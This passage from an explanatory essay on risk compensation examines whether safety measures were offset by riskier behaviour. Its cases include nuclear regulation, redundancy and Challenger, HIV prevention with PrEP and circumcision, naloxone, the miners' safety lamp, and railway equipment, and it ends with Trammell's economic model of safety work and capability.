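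Neither study can measure the risk of a catastrophe. An owner loses money whenever a reactor stops, so it has a strong reason to prevent ordinary breakdowns but less reason to prevent a disaster whose costs fall mostly on other people. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the owner of Three Mile Island may have lost more than the public did, whereas Chernobyl did enormous damage beyond the plant. American law also limits what owners must pay after an accident. Hausman therefore thinks her result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant about to shut for good, whose owner has little future revenue to protect.

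### Does redundancy make organisations careless?

Redundancy means having more than one component or person able to do the same job, like the two diesel generators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire. He describes three ways redundancy can fail, in passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*.

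An extra component can disable the others. In Sagan's example, 40% of an aircraft's engine failures destroy all the other engines. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing (an unrealistic figure used for simplicity), the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. People can also take less care because they expect somebody else to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. These two problems can make redundancy fail even if nobody uses the safety gain to produce more.

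His third problem, overcompensation, is risk compensation. He says an organisation that feels safer may take on more dangerous work, such as "producing more nuclear energy". He also says that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away, though that example concerns users rather than an organisation. His main example of an organisation is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

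Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might affect the seals. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold stiffened both seals, and they failed.

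Many people instead blame political pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had gradually led well-meaning staff to accept dangerous conditions as normal. Sagan replies that neither explains why the managers changed their minds that night. The second seal clearly affected their decision, but we can't tell whether they would have cancelled the launch without it. The pressure to launch and the belief in a backup could also both have influenced them.

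Several specialists thought Sagan had overstated his case. Yellman (*Redundancy in Designs*, 2006) argued that Sagan had overemphasised redundancy's pitfalls, and Apostolakis (*Redundancy and nuclear security*, 2004) thought the idea had little relevance to nuclear security. Bunn (*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, 2004) agreed that guards affect each other's behaviour, but objected that no public data showed how much.

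Bunn showed how much the assumed numbers matter in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The whole force's chance of stopping an attack then peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each additional guard instead lowers every guard's chance by 15% of its current level, the force's chance peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn also thought that guards might fight harder in a larger force because they would expect to win, and he proposed using mock attacks to find out.

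Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found that overcompensation alone didn't reduce security. Managers in the model opened more risky facilities when they felt secure and hired more guards to protect them, and they cut back when security fell. The model assumes that managers notice a fall in security and respond to it. This assumption is doubtful for reactors, because a plant can run for decades at a higher risk of meltdown without an accident to reveal it.

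Nuclear operators do use safety margins to produce more, as uprates and servicing reactors at power show, so Sagan was right about the direction of the effect. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the safety gain this offsets across the industry, and Challenger doesn't help much in estimating it. Emergency shutdowns fell as output grew, which is evidence against a large offset in everyday safety but weaker evidence against one for catastrophes.

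### Relaxing the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. He told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm. In the order, he argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without weighing the downsides, and that new technology was likely to make nuclear power safer. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), from a free-market think tank, goes further and proposes letting market conditions determine insurance and safety. It objects that government involvement favours companies that lobby.

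These arguments mostly concern cost, better designs and lobbying, and don't rely on the industry's past safety record. But relaxing a rule because reactors are expected to be safer is still risk compensation by a regulator. That can be reasonable if the rule was costly and achieved little. A good safety record doesn't show that the rule achieved little, because the rule may have helped produce that record. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may not have caused this, but the result is a reason to be careful about shortening them.

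The May 2025 order also aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. If each of today's 94 reactors had a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, there would be a core-damage accident about every 106 years. With four times as many reactors at the same risk, there would be one about every 27 years. Safer new reactors would slow this increase, but even perfectly safe ones wouldn't reduce the risk from those already running. The thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174 apply to one reactor at a time, so they don't limit the combined risk from all reactors.

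## HIV prevention: a field that measured compensation

HIV researchers expected risk compensation well before there was a pill to prevent HIV. Some had linked the arrival of effective HIV treatment in the 1990s to riskier sex, and in 2006 researchers asked in the *BMJ* whether compensation was the "Achilles' heel" of new prevention methods. Researchers then measured it in their trials, which anaesthetists never did. They found that many people used condoms less once a drug protected them, but that HIV infections still fell steeply. Most of the harm from compensation seems to have been other infections.

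Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It is usually a daily pill of two drugs that stop the virus from copying itself. The fear was that users would give up condoms, which, unlike PrEP, also protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis.

### Why a blinded trial hides compensation

In a blinded trial, researchers give some people the drug and others an identical placebo, and nobody knows who has which. If being in the trial leads both groups to have 20% more risky sex, infections rise by about a fifth in both, and the ratio between them stays the same. The trial therefore measures what the drug does, without the effect of feeling protected. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* that earlier PrEP trials used placebos partly for this reason.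 Because participants don't know whether they have the drug, such a trial is a poor way to find out how people behave when they know they are taking a drug that works.

The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries from 2007 to 2009. HIV infections were 44% lower in the group that got the drug. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, looked for compensation by comparing participants according to which pill they *thought* they had. Those who thought they had the drug were no more likely to start having receptive anal sex without a condom than those who thought they had the placebo (risk ratio 0.9, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 1.4). New syphilis cases fell in both groups, from about 6 per 100 person-years in the first year to 3.9 in the third. (A person-year is one person followed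 for one year.)

Marcus and colleagues also looked at the placebo group alone. Since the pills gave no protection, participants who felt protected should have caught HIV more often if that feeling led them to take more risks. They caught it slightly less often, though the numbers were too small to rule out an increase.

All of this is weak evidence about PrEP in ordinary use. After 12 weeks, 65% of participants said they didn't know which pill they were taking. Only 177 of the 2,205 who answered (8%) thought both that they had the drug and that it worked very well. All participants also had monthly counselling about reducing risk, and the results came out only after follow-up ended.

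### What people did when they knew

PROUD was the first randomised PrEP trial without a placebo. McCormack and colleagues recruited 544 men at 13 English sexual health clinics, all of whom had recently had anal sex without a condom. The researchers gave half the men PrEP immediately and asked the rest to wait a year. Each man knew which group he was in, so the trial could detect risk compensation.

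| Outcome | PrEP immediately | PrEP after a year |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infections per 100 person-years | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners | 21% | 12% |
| Any bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia | 36% | 32% |

HIV infections were 86% lower in the PrEP group, and that figure already includes any change in behaviour. A perfect drug would have cut infections by 100%, so changed behaviour cancelled at most 14% of the engineering effect, or 36% if the true reduction was at the bottom of the trial's uncertainty range. The true offset share was probably close to zero, because of the three men in the PrEP group who caught HIV, one had probably caught it before starting PrEP and the other two had apparently run out of pills months earlier.

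At least some of the men took more risks. The difference in the second row of the table is statistically significant, though only about three quarters of the men filled in the questionnaire after a year. The evidence on other infections is less clear. Men on PrEP came to the clinic more often and had more tests (4.2 on average, against 3.6), and more testing leads to more diagnoses. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for this, the two groups did not differ significantly.

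PrEP did much better in PROUD than in iPrEx, probably because only PROUD's participants knew they were taking the real drug, and people take pills more reliably when they know that. In iPrEx, participants with detectable levels of the drug in their blood had 92% fewer infections. The benefit of knowing about the protection, which led people to take the pills more reliably, was therefore much larger than the harm from riskier sex.

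### More of the other infections

PROUD was too small to settle whether PrEP increases other infections. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) pooled 17 open-label studies, in which participants knew they were taking PrEP. Most of the studies that measured condom use found that people had more sex without condoms after starting PrEP. The odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis rose by 59%, and the odds of any sexually transmitted infection rose by 24%, though the 24% increase was just short of statistical significance. The increases were larger in the later studies, when users had better reason to trust the drug.

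These studies had no randomised control group. *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP*, an article from the HIV news service aidsmap, notes that only seven of them measured both behaviour and diagnoses, and that the average user had been on PrEP for just six months.

Extra testing probably explains much of the rise. In Australia's PrEPX study, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Pre exposure HIV prophylaxis may lead to riskier behavior and increased STIs*, 2,981 mostly gay and bisexual men in Victoria took PrEP and had tests every three months. Among participants with earlier test records, STI diagnoses rose by 41% after they started PrEP. Adjusting for testing reduced the rise to 12%.

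Comparisons between different groups of men can mislead even more. An early meta-analysis found that men on PrEP were 25 times as likely to catch gonorrhoea as men in other studies. But the researchers acknowledged that PrEP studies had deliberately recruited men at high risk, according to aidsmap's *Meta-analysis finds high but variable STI rates in PrEP studies*.

Condom use seems to have fallen in many places. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic, who used condoms less over two years but did not report more partners or more recreational drug use. This suggests that they were replacing condoms with PrEP rather than seeking more sex.

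The offset share for HIV leaves out this kind of harm, which shows up as other infections. As a rough estimate from PROUD, for every 100 men who took PrEP for a year, about eight avoided HIV, and clinics diagnosed a bacterial infection in about seven more men, partly because they tested more. Antibiotics usually cure those infections, while HIV needs treatment for life, so the men on PrEP are much better off. But their partners can also catch syphilis or gonorrhoea, and gonorrhoea is becoming harder to treat.

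### Whole cities and countries

Trials follow volunteers, but Australia regularly surveys gay and bisexual men, so we can compare condom use and HIV diagnoses in the wider community over roughly the same years.

Martin Holt and colleagues studied men in Melbourne and Sydney who had anal sex with casual partners. The share who always used condoms fell from 46% in 2013 to 31% in 2017, while the share who were on PrEP and had sex without condoms rose from 1% to 16%. In New South Wales, health authorities began giving PrEP to thousands of men in 2016. Andrew Grulich and colleagues found that HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in the state fell 25%, from 295 in the year before the rollout to 221 in the year after it. Only two men in the programme caught HIV in about 4,100 person-years, and neither had been taking the pills as directed.

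The drop in condom use that came with PrEP is about as clear a case of risk compensation as any in road safety, but total harm from HIV still fell. PrEP doesn't explain the whole decline, because more people with HIV were also getting early treatment, which stops them from passing it on. But if the drop in condom use had cancelled the benefit of PrEP, diagnoses should not have fallen this quickly.

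More recent figures suggest the same. The Kirby Institute reported in 2025 that Australia had about 760 new HIV diagnoses in 2024, roughly a quarter fewer than a decade earlier, while gonorrhoea diagnoses about doubled. These totals cover the whole population, so PrEP users account for only part of either change. In the United States, Patrick Sullivan and colleagues reported in 2025 that HIV diagnoses fell by 38% between 2012 and 2022 in the states with the highest PrEP coverage, and rose by 27% in those with the lowest. States with high PrEP coverage also tend to have better health care in other ways, so PrEP probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

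### Circumcision

Male circumcision removes tissue that is rich in the cells HIV infects. Three African trials with about 11,000 men found that it cut a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by more than half. The men knew whether they had been circumcised, so these trials, like PROUD, measured protection after any compensation. In one trial, the circumcised men had more sexual partners than the control group but still caught HIV much less often. However, men in the trials didn't yet know that circumcision worked, so they had less reason to feel safe than men who were circumcised later.

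*Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 27 studies with 99,292 men. Many of the studies date from after 2007, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began recommending circumcision. Circumcised men had slightly lower odds of sex without a condom (odds ratio 0.91) and almost the same odds of having several partners (1.02). Neither difference was statistically significant. In the studies that followed men over time, the odds ratio for sex without a condom rose from 0.95 at six months to 1.12 after two years or more. Gao and colleagues suggest that the effect of the safer-sex advice given with the operation may have worn off.

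A January 2026 review by Wu and colleagues of 15 studies found no increase in sex without condoms or in numbers of partners among circumcised men who have sex with men. It is less clear that circumcision protects these men, so they may never have felt much safer.

Some studies did find risk compensation. *A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* found that in Uganda, condom use outside marriage fell between 2004 and 2011 among circumcised men but not among other men. The circumcised men were still less likely to have HIV. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* describes studies suggesting that some women who know circumcision protects against HIV also use condoms less, although it mainly protects the man.

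In surveys of 279,351 men from 29 African countries, circumcised men were only 19% less likely to be living with HIV (*The impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection*), compared with a reduction of about 60% in the trials. The researchers had already adjusted for reported sexual behaviour, so compensation is a less likely explanation for the gap. Other possible explanations are that the surveys included traditional circumcisions, which may remove less tissue, and infections that men could have caught before the operation.

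### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by restoring breathing. During the 2000s and 2010s, American states passed laws that made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Users who felt safer might take more opioids or stronger ones.

The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee argued in 2018 that this had happened. They compared states that passed naloxone laws at different times, much as Cohen and Einav had done for seat belts, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts but no overall fall in deaths. They estimated that deaths rose by 14% in the Midwest. Daniel Rees and colleagues, using a similar approach, estimated that the laws cut opioid deaths by about 10%. In 2019, Rahi Abouk and colleagues separated the laws by type and found that deaths were about a third lower after three years where pharmacists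 could supply naloxone on their own authority, while weaker laws had little effect.

A complete offset is easier to imagine here than for PrEP. If wider access cut the chance of dying from an overdose by 10%, then 11% more overdoses would cancel the benefit. With the same 10% cut, overdoses would have to rise by 27% for deaths to rise by 14%. If PrEP cuts the risk of infection per encounter by 86%, users would need to have about seven times as much risky sex to cancel the benefit.

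But the extra emergency visits aren't good evidence of compensation, since a person whom naloxone saves may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died. The rise in the Midwest also came as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading there. Drug users also have reasons not to rely on naloxone, since somebody else usually has to give it and it can cause painful withdrawal. On balance, laws that actually got naloxone to people probably saved lives, but these studies are too imprecise to rule out that compensation offset a sizeable part of the benefit.

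### What measuring compensation achieved

Measuring compensation doesn't seem to have led health authorities to reject PrEP, circumcision or naloxone, and mostly served to answer an objection. The WHO recommended PrEP for everyone at substantial risk in 2015. *Effectiveness and safety of oral HIV preexposure prophylaxis for all populations* (Fonner, Dalglish and colleagues, 2016), a review partly written by WHO staff, included sexual behaviour among the outcomes for judging the drug and found no evidence of compensation. Two years later, Traeger and colleagues did find some evidence of it, but by then the fall in HIV was hard to deny. American regulators made naloxone available without a prescription in 2023, although economists had not settled their dispute over compensation.

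Measuring compensation may have caused some delay in access to PrEP. The United States approved PrEP in 2012 based on blinded trials, while British specialist associations advised doctors to prescribe it only in research. The PROUD trial recruited its first participant that November and offered PrEP to all participants in October 2014, once the benefit was obvious. At the trial's infection rates, starting PrEP at once would have prevented about 17 of the 20 infections in the group that waited. But few of those men could have got PrEP outside the trial, and England did not fund it routinely until 2020, mainly because of arguments over who should pay.

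The clearest practical result was more testing. NATAP, an American HIV advocacy group, reported that the researchers who conducted the early meta-analysis called for PrEP users to be tested for other infections every three months. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended this for men who have sex with men. In 2024 it also advised doctors to discuss an antibiotic taken after sex with men who had recently had one of these infections. Both measures address infections that PrEP does not prevent, without requiring anyone to go back to condoms.

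Doctors regularly test PrEP users for HIV because someone who starts PrEP with an undetected infection can develop a drug-resistant virus, as two men in PROUD did. Doctors would need to do this even if nobody had worried about compensation.

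## Miners' lamps and railway equipment in the nineteenth century

The miners' safety lamp was designed to prevent explosions, but recorded deaths from explosions in British coal mines rose after its invention. Mine owners used the lamp to work seams they had thought too dangerous, so it is probably the best candidate for a safety device that failed to reduce total deaths. The records are too poor to show how much of the rise was due to risk compensation. Railway companies later argued that safety equipment would make their workers careless, but the evidence mostly contradicted them.

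### How the lamp works

Coal seams release methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. The main alternative to a candle was the steel mill, a wheel that a worker turned against flint to make sparks. It gave little light and could still set off the gas. A local society formed after the Felling disaster and asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help.

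*Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how Davy looked for a lamp that would let light out but keep heat in. He tried narrow glass tubes, then nested metal cylinders, and by the end of 1815 had found that a cylinder of wire gauze was enough. Air and firedamp enter through the holes, and the gas burns inside. As hot gas passes back out, the metal absorbs so much of its heat that it can't ignite the gas outside. The flame also burns higher and bluer in firedamp, which warns the miner.

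### Opening dangerous seams

John Hodgson, a local rector, and others first tested the gauze lamp underground in January 1816. Thirteen years later John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north-east, told the House of Lords in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* that the lamp had reduced explosions, but that loss of life had been "nearly about the same" as before. He attributed this to owners working much more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp. They had also reopened old collieries.

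A device can make every seam safer and still increase deaths this way. Suppose explosions in a colliery's old seam kill ten men a decade when the miners use candles, and would kill five if they used lamps. The owner introduces lamps and also opens a gassier seam, where explosions kill seven men a decade with lamps but would have killed 40 with candles. Total deaths rise from ten to twelve a decade. The engineers expected five fewer deaths and the colliery had two more, so the offset share is 140%.

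This resembles surgeons operating on sicker patients, except that those patients might have died without surgery, while the miners needed the work but would not have died if the coal had been left in the ground.

At Wallsend colliery, miners could work the Bensham seam only with safety lamps. An explosion at the colliery killed 52 people in 1821. The owners carried on mining, and another explosion killed 102 in 1835. At the inquest, Buddle called the seam dangerous, but the coroner told the jury it was not their business to decide whether anyone should be working it.

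### Deaths before and after the lamp

The 1835 explosion happened while a parliamentary committee was investigating mine accidents. Boyd reports in *Coal Mines Inspection* that the committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, a rise of 20%. The committee attributed the rise to higher output, larger workings and gassier seams.

The historian Michael Flinn estimated that coal output in the north-east, then Britain's main coalfield, grew from about 4.5 million tons in 1800 to 5.4 million in 1815 and 6.9 million in 1830. The average outputs for each period in the table are estimates based on these figures.

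| | 18 years before the lamp | 18 years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths a year | 25 | 30 |
| North-east output a year | about 4.9 million tons | about 6.3 million tons |
| Deaths per million tons | about 5.1 | about 4.7 |

If nearly all the recorded deaths were in the north-east, deaths per ton there therefore fell only slightly. Deaths per ton of national output, which grew faster, fell by about a fifth. Either is a poor result for a lamp that some people had expected to end explosions.

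The risk per miner is harder to estimate because there doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the workforce in the first period. Buddle put the workforce on the rivers Tyne and Wear at 21,000 in 1829. If that was typical of the second period, the risk per miner fell only if the earlier workforce averaged fewer than about 17,400. If the workforce grew in line with output, each miner was slightly safer even though total deaths rose.

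James reports a much better trend, with deaths per million tons in the north-east rising steeply until 1815 and then falling just as steeply. But the years just before the lamp was introduced were unusually bad, so starting the comparison there makes the later fall look large.

The choice of dividing year also affects another set of figures. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century* reproduces John Sykes's counts, taken from newspapers, of north-east miners killed in accidents. They rose from 323 in 1800–14 to 587 in 1815–29. But a flood at Heaton and an explosion at Newbottle killed more than 130 people in 1815, before the gauze lamp was used underground. If Sykes counted both, moving 1815 and these deaths to the earlier period reduces the rise in yearly deaths from 82% to about 14%, which is less than the growth in output. His counts had been rising quickly long before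 the lamp, from 47 in 1770–84 to 170 in 1785–99.

### Was it compensation?

Better recording could explain some of the rise. Boyd says that owners had always stifled inquiries into accidents, and that inquests became frequent only from about 1814, just before the lamp arrived. Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, had fuller details of explosions after 1805 than before. But people noticed large explosions even without inquests. Two in 1805 and the one at Felling together killed 165 people, equal to more than a third of the committee's total for the years before the lamp.

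The committee admitted that its returns were defective and that many counties had sent none. It also estimated 954 deaths for the 25 years before 1835. Subtracting the 538 deaths after the lamp's introduction leaves 416 for the last few years before it. Only about 31 of the committee's pre-lamp total then remain for the dozen years before those. But the two explosions in 1805 alone killed 73 people, so the committee can't have counted the same thing each time. With data this bad, the apparent 20% rise in deaths could be a fall.

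Explosions were already increasing towards the end of the eighteenth century because miners were digging deeper seams, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum. So some of the dangerous mining after 1815 would probably have happened without the lamp, though Buddle's evidence suggests that a lot of it would not.

The lamp itself was less safe than its supporters hoped. One broken wire in the gauze could let the flame pass through, and so could a strong draught. In 1886 the MP Thomas Burt, in a question recorded in Hansard, cited experiments showing that the lamp was "utterly unsafe" in air moving faster than six feet per second. The air in Buddle's standard ventilation moved at three feet per second in 1813, so a miner walking against it at an ordinary pace would have exposed the lamp to air moving faster than that limit. Stronger ventilation removed gas but made an unshielded lamp more dangerous.

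Many miners also preferred candles because the lamp was dim. The Engineer's *Lighting the way for mine safety* describes an 1866 report that attributed many deaths indirectly to bad light. About 1,000 British miners a year were dying at the time, most of them in accidents other than explosions. When the scientist Michael Faraday investigated an explosion at Haswell colliery in 1844, he discovered that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle.

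Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* attributed the increase in explosions to miners' ignorance and carelessness with the lamp. In 1842 the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines printed instructions for colliers by a writer who had often seen them treat precautions with indifference. But miners had been careless with firedamp long before the lamp. Boyd quotes a seventeenth-century account of Welsh miners who "made sport of" the gas until it badly burned one of them. Carelessness counts as risk compensation only if the lamp increased it. The 1835 committee thought that "false reliance" on the lamp had contributed to some disasters, but it could not measure how often.

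Mine owners may also have relied too much on the safety lamp. In 1852 another parliamentary committee concluded that they had neglected ventilation because they trusted the lamp. If so, poor ventilation was partly risk compensation and not a separate explanation. Three thousand Durham colliers had complained to Parliament about bad ventilation, according to Hansard for March 1845. But not every manager cut back on ventilation. In 1813 Buddle thought about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute was enough, and by 1829 he wanted 18,000 at one of his collieries.

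Owners clearly responded to the lamp by opening more dangerous workings, and both Buddle and the 1835 committee knew it. Nobody measured how many deaths this caused, and a lamp that failed in a draught could have produced similar totals even if owners had opened no new seams. The evidence is consistent with a large offset, possibly over 100%, but doesn't establish one.

### What reduced deaths later

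Official counts, which Hansard's *Colliery explosions* lists by decade, show that explosion deaths eventually fell.

| Period | Deaths from explosions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–59 | 2,078 | 231 |
| 1860–69 | 2,445 | 245 |
| 1870–79 | 2,372 | 237 |
| 1880–89 | 1,870 | 187 |
| 1890–99 | 1,269 | 127 |
| 1900–09 | 901 | 90 |
| 1910–19 | 1,419 | 142 |
| 1920–29 | 389 | 39 |

British coal output roughly quadrupled between the 1850s and the 1900s, and deaths per ton fell by about 90%. Total deaths barely changed until the 1880s, but output had doubled by then, so deaths per ton were already falling.

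By this time Parliament was regulating safety underground. An Act of 1850 created government inspectors. The Act of 1860 required owners to ventilate mines constantly so that workplaces were normally fit for work, and to fence off unfit places as far as possible. It also required an authorised person to examine and lock each safety lamp before use. After a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft at Hartley colliery in 1862 and 204 people died, Parliament required mines to have a second way out. The Act of 1872 introduced certificates for managers and required them to withdraw workers when gas made a mine dangerous.

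These rules restricted how owners could exploit a safer lamp. An owner could still open a deep or gassy seam, but he had to ventilate it, provide an escape route and stop work if gas built up. The laws did not limit total deaths or the amount of coal mined.

Lamps also improved. Most of those made after 1882 had a metal shield around the gauze to protect the flame from draughts. Engineers also learned that coal dust can explode. *How Does It Explode?*, by Murray and Silvestre, traces how this knowledge developed across Europe. The effects of these improvements are hard to separate from those of the laws. In France, firedamp deaths fell by three quarters between 1885 and the turn of the century, while the number of miners grew by two thirds. But in 1906 a single explosion spread by coal dust killed about 1,100 people at Courrières.

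### Would safety equipment make railway workers careless?

Peltzman made his argument about cars in 1975, but railway companies had used a version of it a century earlier. Critics of the block system, which divides a line into sections and admits only one train to each, said that drivers who trusted the signals would become reckless. British managers also resisted giving drivers a cab to shelter them from the weather, arguing that a comfortable driver might fall asleep. Many drivers drank to cope with the cold, so companies had to check that they were sober before they set off. In the United States, critics of automatic electric signals predicted that drivers would come to depend on the signals and crash when a storm disabled them.

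Captain Henry Tyler, who inspected railways for the British government, replied in his annual reports for 1872 and 1873. He accepted that workers might trust equipment too much, but said experience had shown that the risk was far greater without it. He also thought that a lack of proper equipment often caused carelessness, because workers who had to take risks to do their jobs stopped noticing them, whereas proper equipment made it easier to enforce safe habits. Tyler knew the accident record well, but he did not estimate what share of the equipment's safety benefit was offset by carelessness.

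British officials guarded against one kind of risk compensation by insisting that automatic signals be used only in addition to signalmen. ICAO later similarly refused to let collision-avoidance equipment replace normal spacing between aircraft.

In June 1889 part of an excursion train rolled back down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing about 80 people. Within months Parliament made the block system and automatic brakes compulsory for passenger trains. In 1901 British train accidents killed no passengers, although there were three serious crashes in 1906. Many companies had installed the equipment before they had to, so the change after 1889 shows only part of the equipment's effect.

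American railway workers used to step between moving cars to join them by hand. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and brakes that the driver could control from the engine. The table gives approximate figures from the federal railway regulator.

| | 1893 | 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| Railway employees | 870,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Killed while coupling cars | 430 | 310 |
| Injured while coupling cars | 11,300 | 4,000 |
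| Employees killed in all accidents | 2,700 | 3,600 |

Coupling deaths per employee halved and injuries fell by about three quarters, so workers can't have cancelled the benefit by handling the couplers more carelessly. Total deaths rose by a third while the workforce grew by half, so the overall death rate fell by only about a tenth. Better brakes also allowed companies to run longer and faster freight trains, and this compensation by organisations may be one reason the rate didn't fall further.

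In *Railroad Accidents*, Richards complained that carelessness still caused many accidents despite the safety appliances that American companies had installed. He may have been right, but that isn't evidence that the appliances made anyone less careful.

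## Why some safety gains were offset and others were not

Changed behaviour cancelled little of the benefit of seat belts and HIV drugs, but it may have cancelled all the benefit of the miners' lamp. The table compares the six cases, with mines and railways in separate rows. The last column mixes several kinds of estimate, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Case | Risk per use | Absolute risk | Who could compensate | Attention to compensation | Estimated offset |
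|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Deaths per mile fell by two thirds, 1975–2010 | Deaths fell by a quarter | Drivers, carmakers, governments setting speed limits | Informal, then measured afterwards | Seat belts −20% to 10%; anti-lock brakes about 100%, counting crashes |
| Airlines (world) | Deaths per boarding fell 39-fold from 1968–77 to 2018–22 | Deaths fell from about 1,100 a year to 230 | Air traffic authorities, airlines, pilots | Rule applied to decisions | Under 20% from extra flying |
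| Anaesthesia (France) | Deaths per anaesthetic fell sixfold | Deaths fell by two thirds | Hospitals, surgeons, anaesthetists | Informal | At most a third to a half |
| Nuclear power (US) | Emergency shutdowns fell; meltdown risk uncertain | Same | Operators, regulators | Rule applied to decisions | Not measured |
| HIV prevention (PrEP) | Infections fell 86% in an open trial | Diagnoses fell 25% in New South Wales | Users and their partners | Measured in trials | Probably near zero for HIV, but more of other infections |
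| Coal mines (Britain, after the lamp) | Deaths per ton fell slightly, if at all | Recorded explosion deaths rose 20% | Owners, miners | Informal | Possibly over 100% |
| Railway couplers (US) | Coupling deaths per employee halved | Coupling deaths fell from 430 to 310 a year | Companies, workers | Informal | Small among workers; unmeasured among companies |

How closely a field studied risk compensation doesn't explain why some safety gains were offset and others were not. French anaesthetists and the 1835 committee on mine accidents both noticed riskier use but didn't estimate how much of the safety gain it offset, yet deaths fell in the hospitals and rose in the mines. HIV researchers measured compensation more carefully than any other group in the table, and many men on PrEP still used condoms less.

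A better predictor of whether a safety gain was offset is how much the danger had been holding people back. Mine owners had left whole seams unworked because they were too dangerous, so the safety lamp gave them a lot of new coal to dig. A commuter who puts on a seat belt has little to gain from driving faster.

### Trammell's model

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of this idea. His example is an AI lab, but the equations apply equally to an aircraft maker or a mine owner. There are three quantities:

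- **S** is the amount of safety work that other people have already done.
- **C** is the capability the developer chooses, meaning how powerful the product is and how widely people use it. Trammell measures it by its benefit to the developer, so every unit is worth the same.
- **k** is how much better the developer thinks it is to go without the product than to suffer a catastrophe.

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). It is 1 if the developer builds nothing, falls as capability grows, and rises with safety work. A developer who avoids catastrophe gets C + k, and one who doesn't gets nothing, so the expected payoff is

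e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1 ÷ (C + k) and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion 1 ÷ S, for each unit added. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

C = S − k

or zero if S is less than k. Putting this back into the survival formula gives e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S grows if k is positive. The table shows what happens when k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a maximum of 3.

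| Safety work (S) | C, no limit | Survival | C, at most 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

If the developer kept C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead, the developer raises C and the risk rises to 53%, an offset share of about 180%. This choice is rational for the developer because the bigger prize makes up for the lower chance of getting it, and the expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

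With a limit on C, the developer can't exploit any safety work beyond S = 4, so all of that work raises the chance of survival. As S increases, the chance of survival therefore falls at first and then recovers.

### Flying, racing and heroin

Trammell thinks aviation followed this U-shape. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work therefore increased crashes by making flight worth attempting. Later safety work made each flight so much safer that people couldn't take enough extra risk to offset the gain.

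He switches measures halfway, from the number of crashes to the risk per flight. But total airline deaths have also fallen since the 1970s, so the recovery shows up in absolute risk too. The early part of the U is close to true by definition, since an activity causes no deaths before anyone does it. It is also a weak argument against early aircraft safety work, because people gained the benefit of flying along with the risk.

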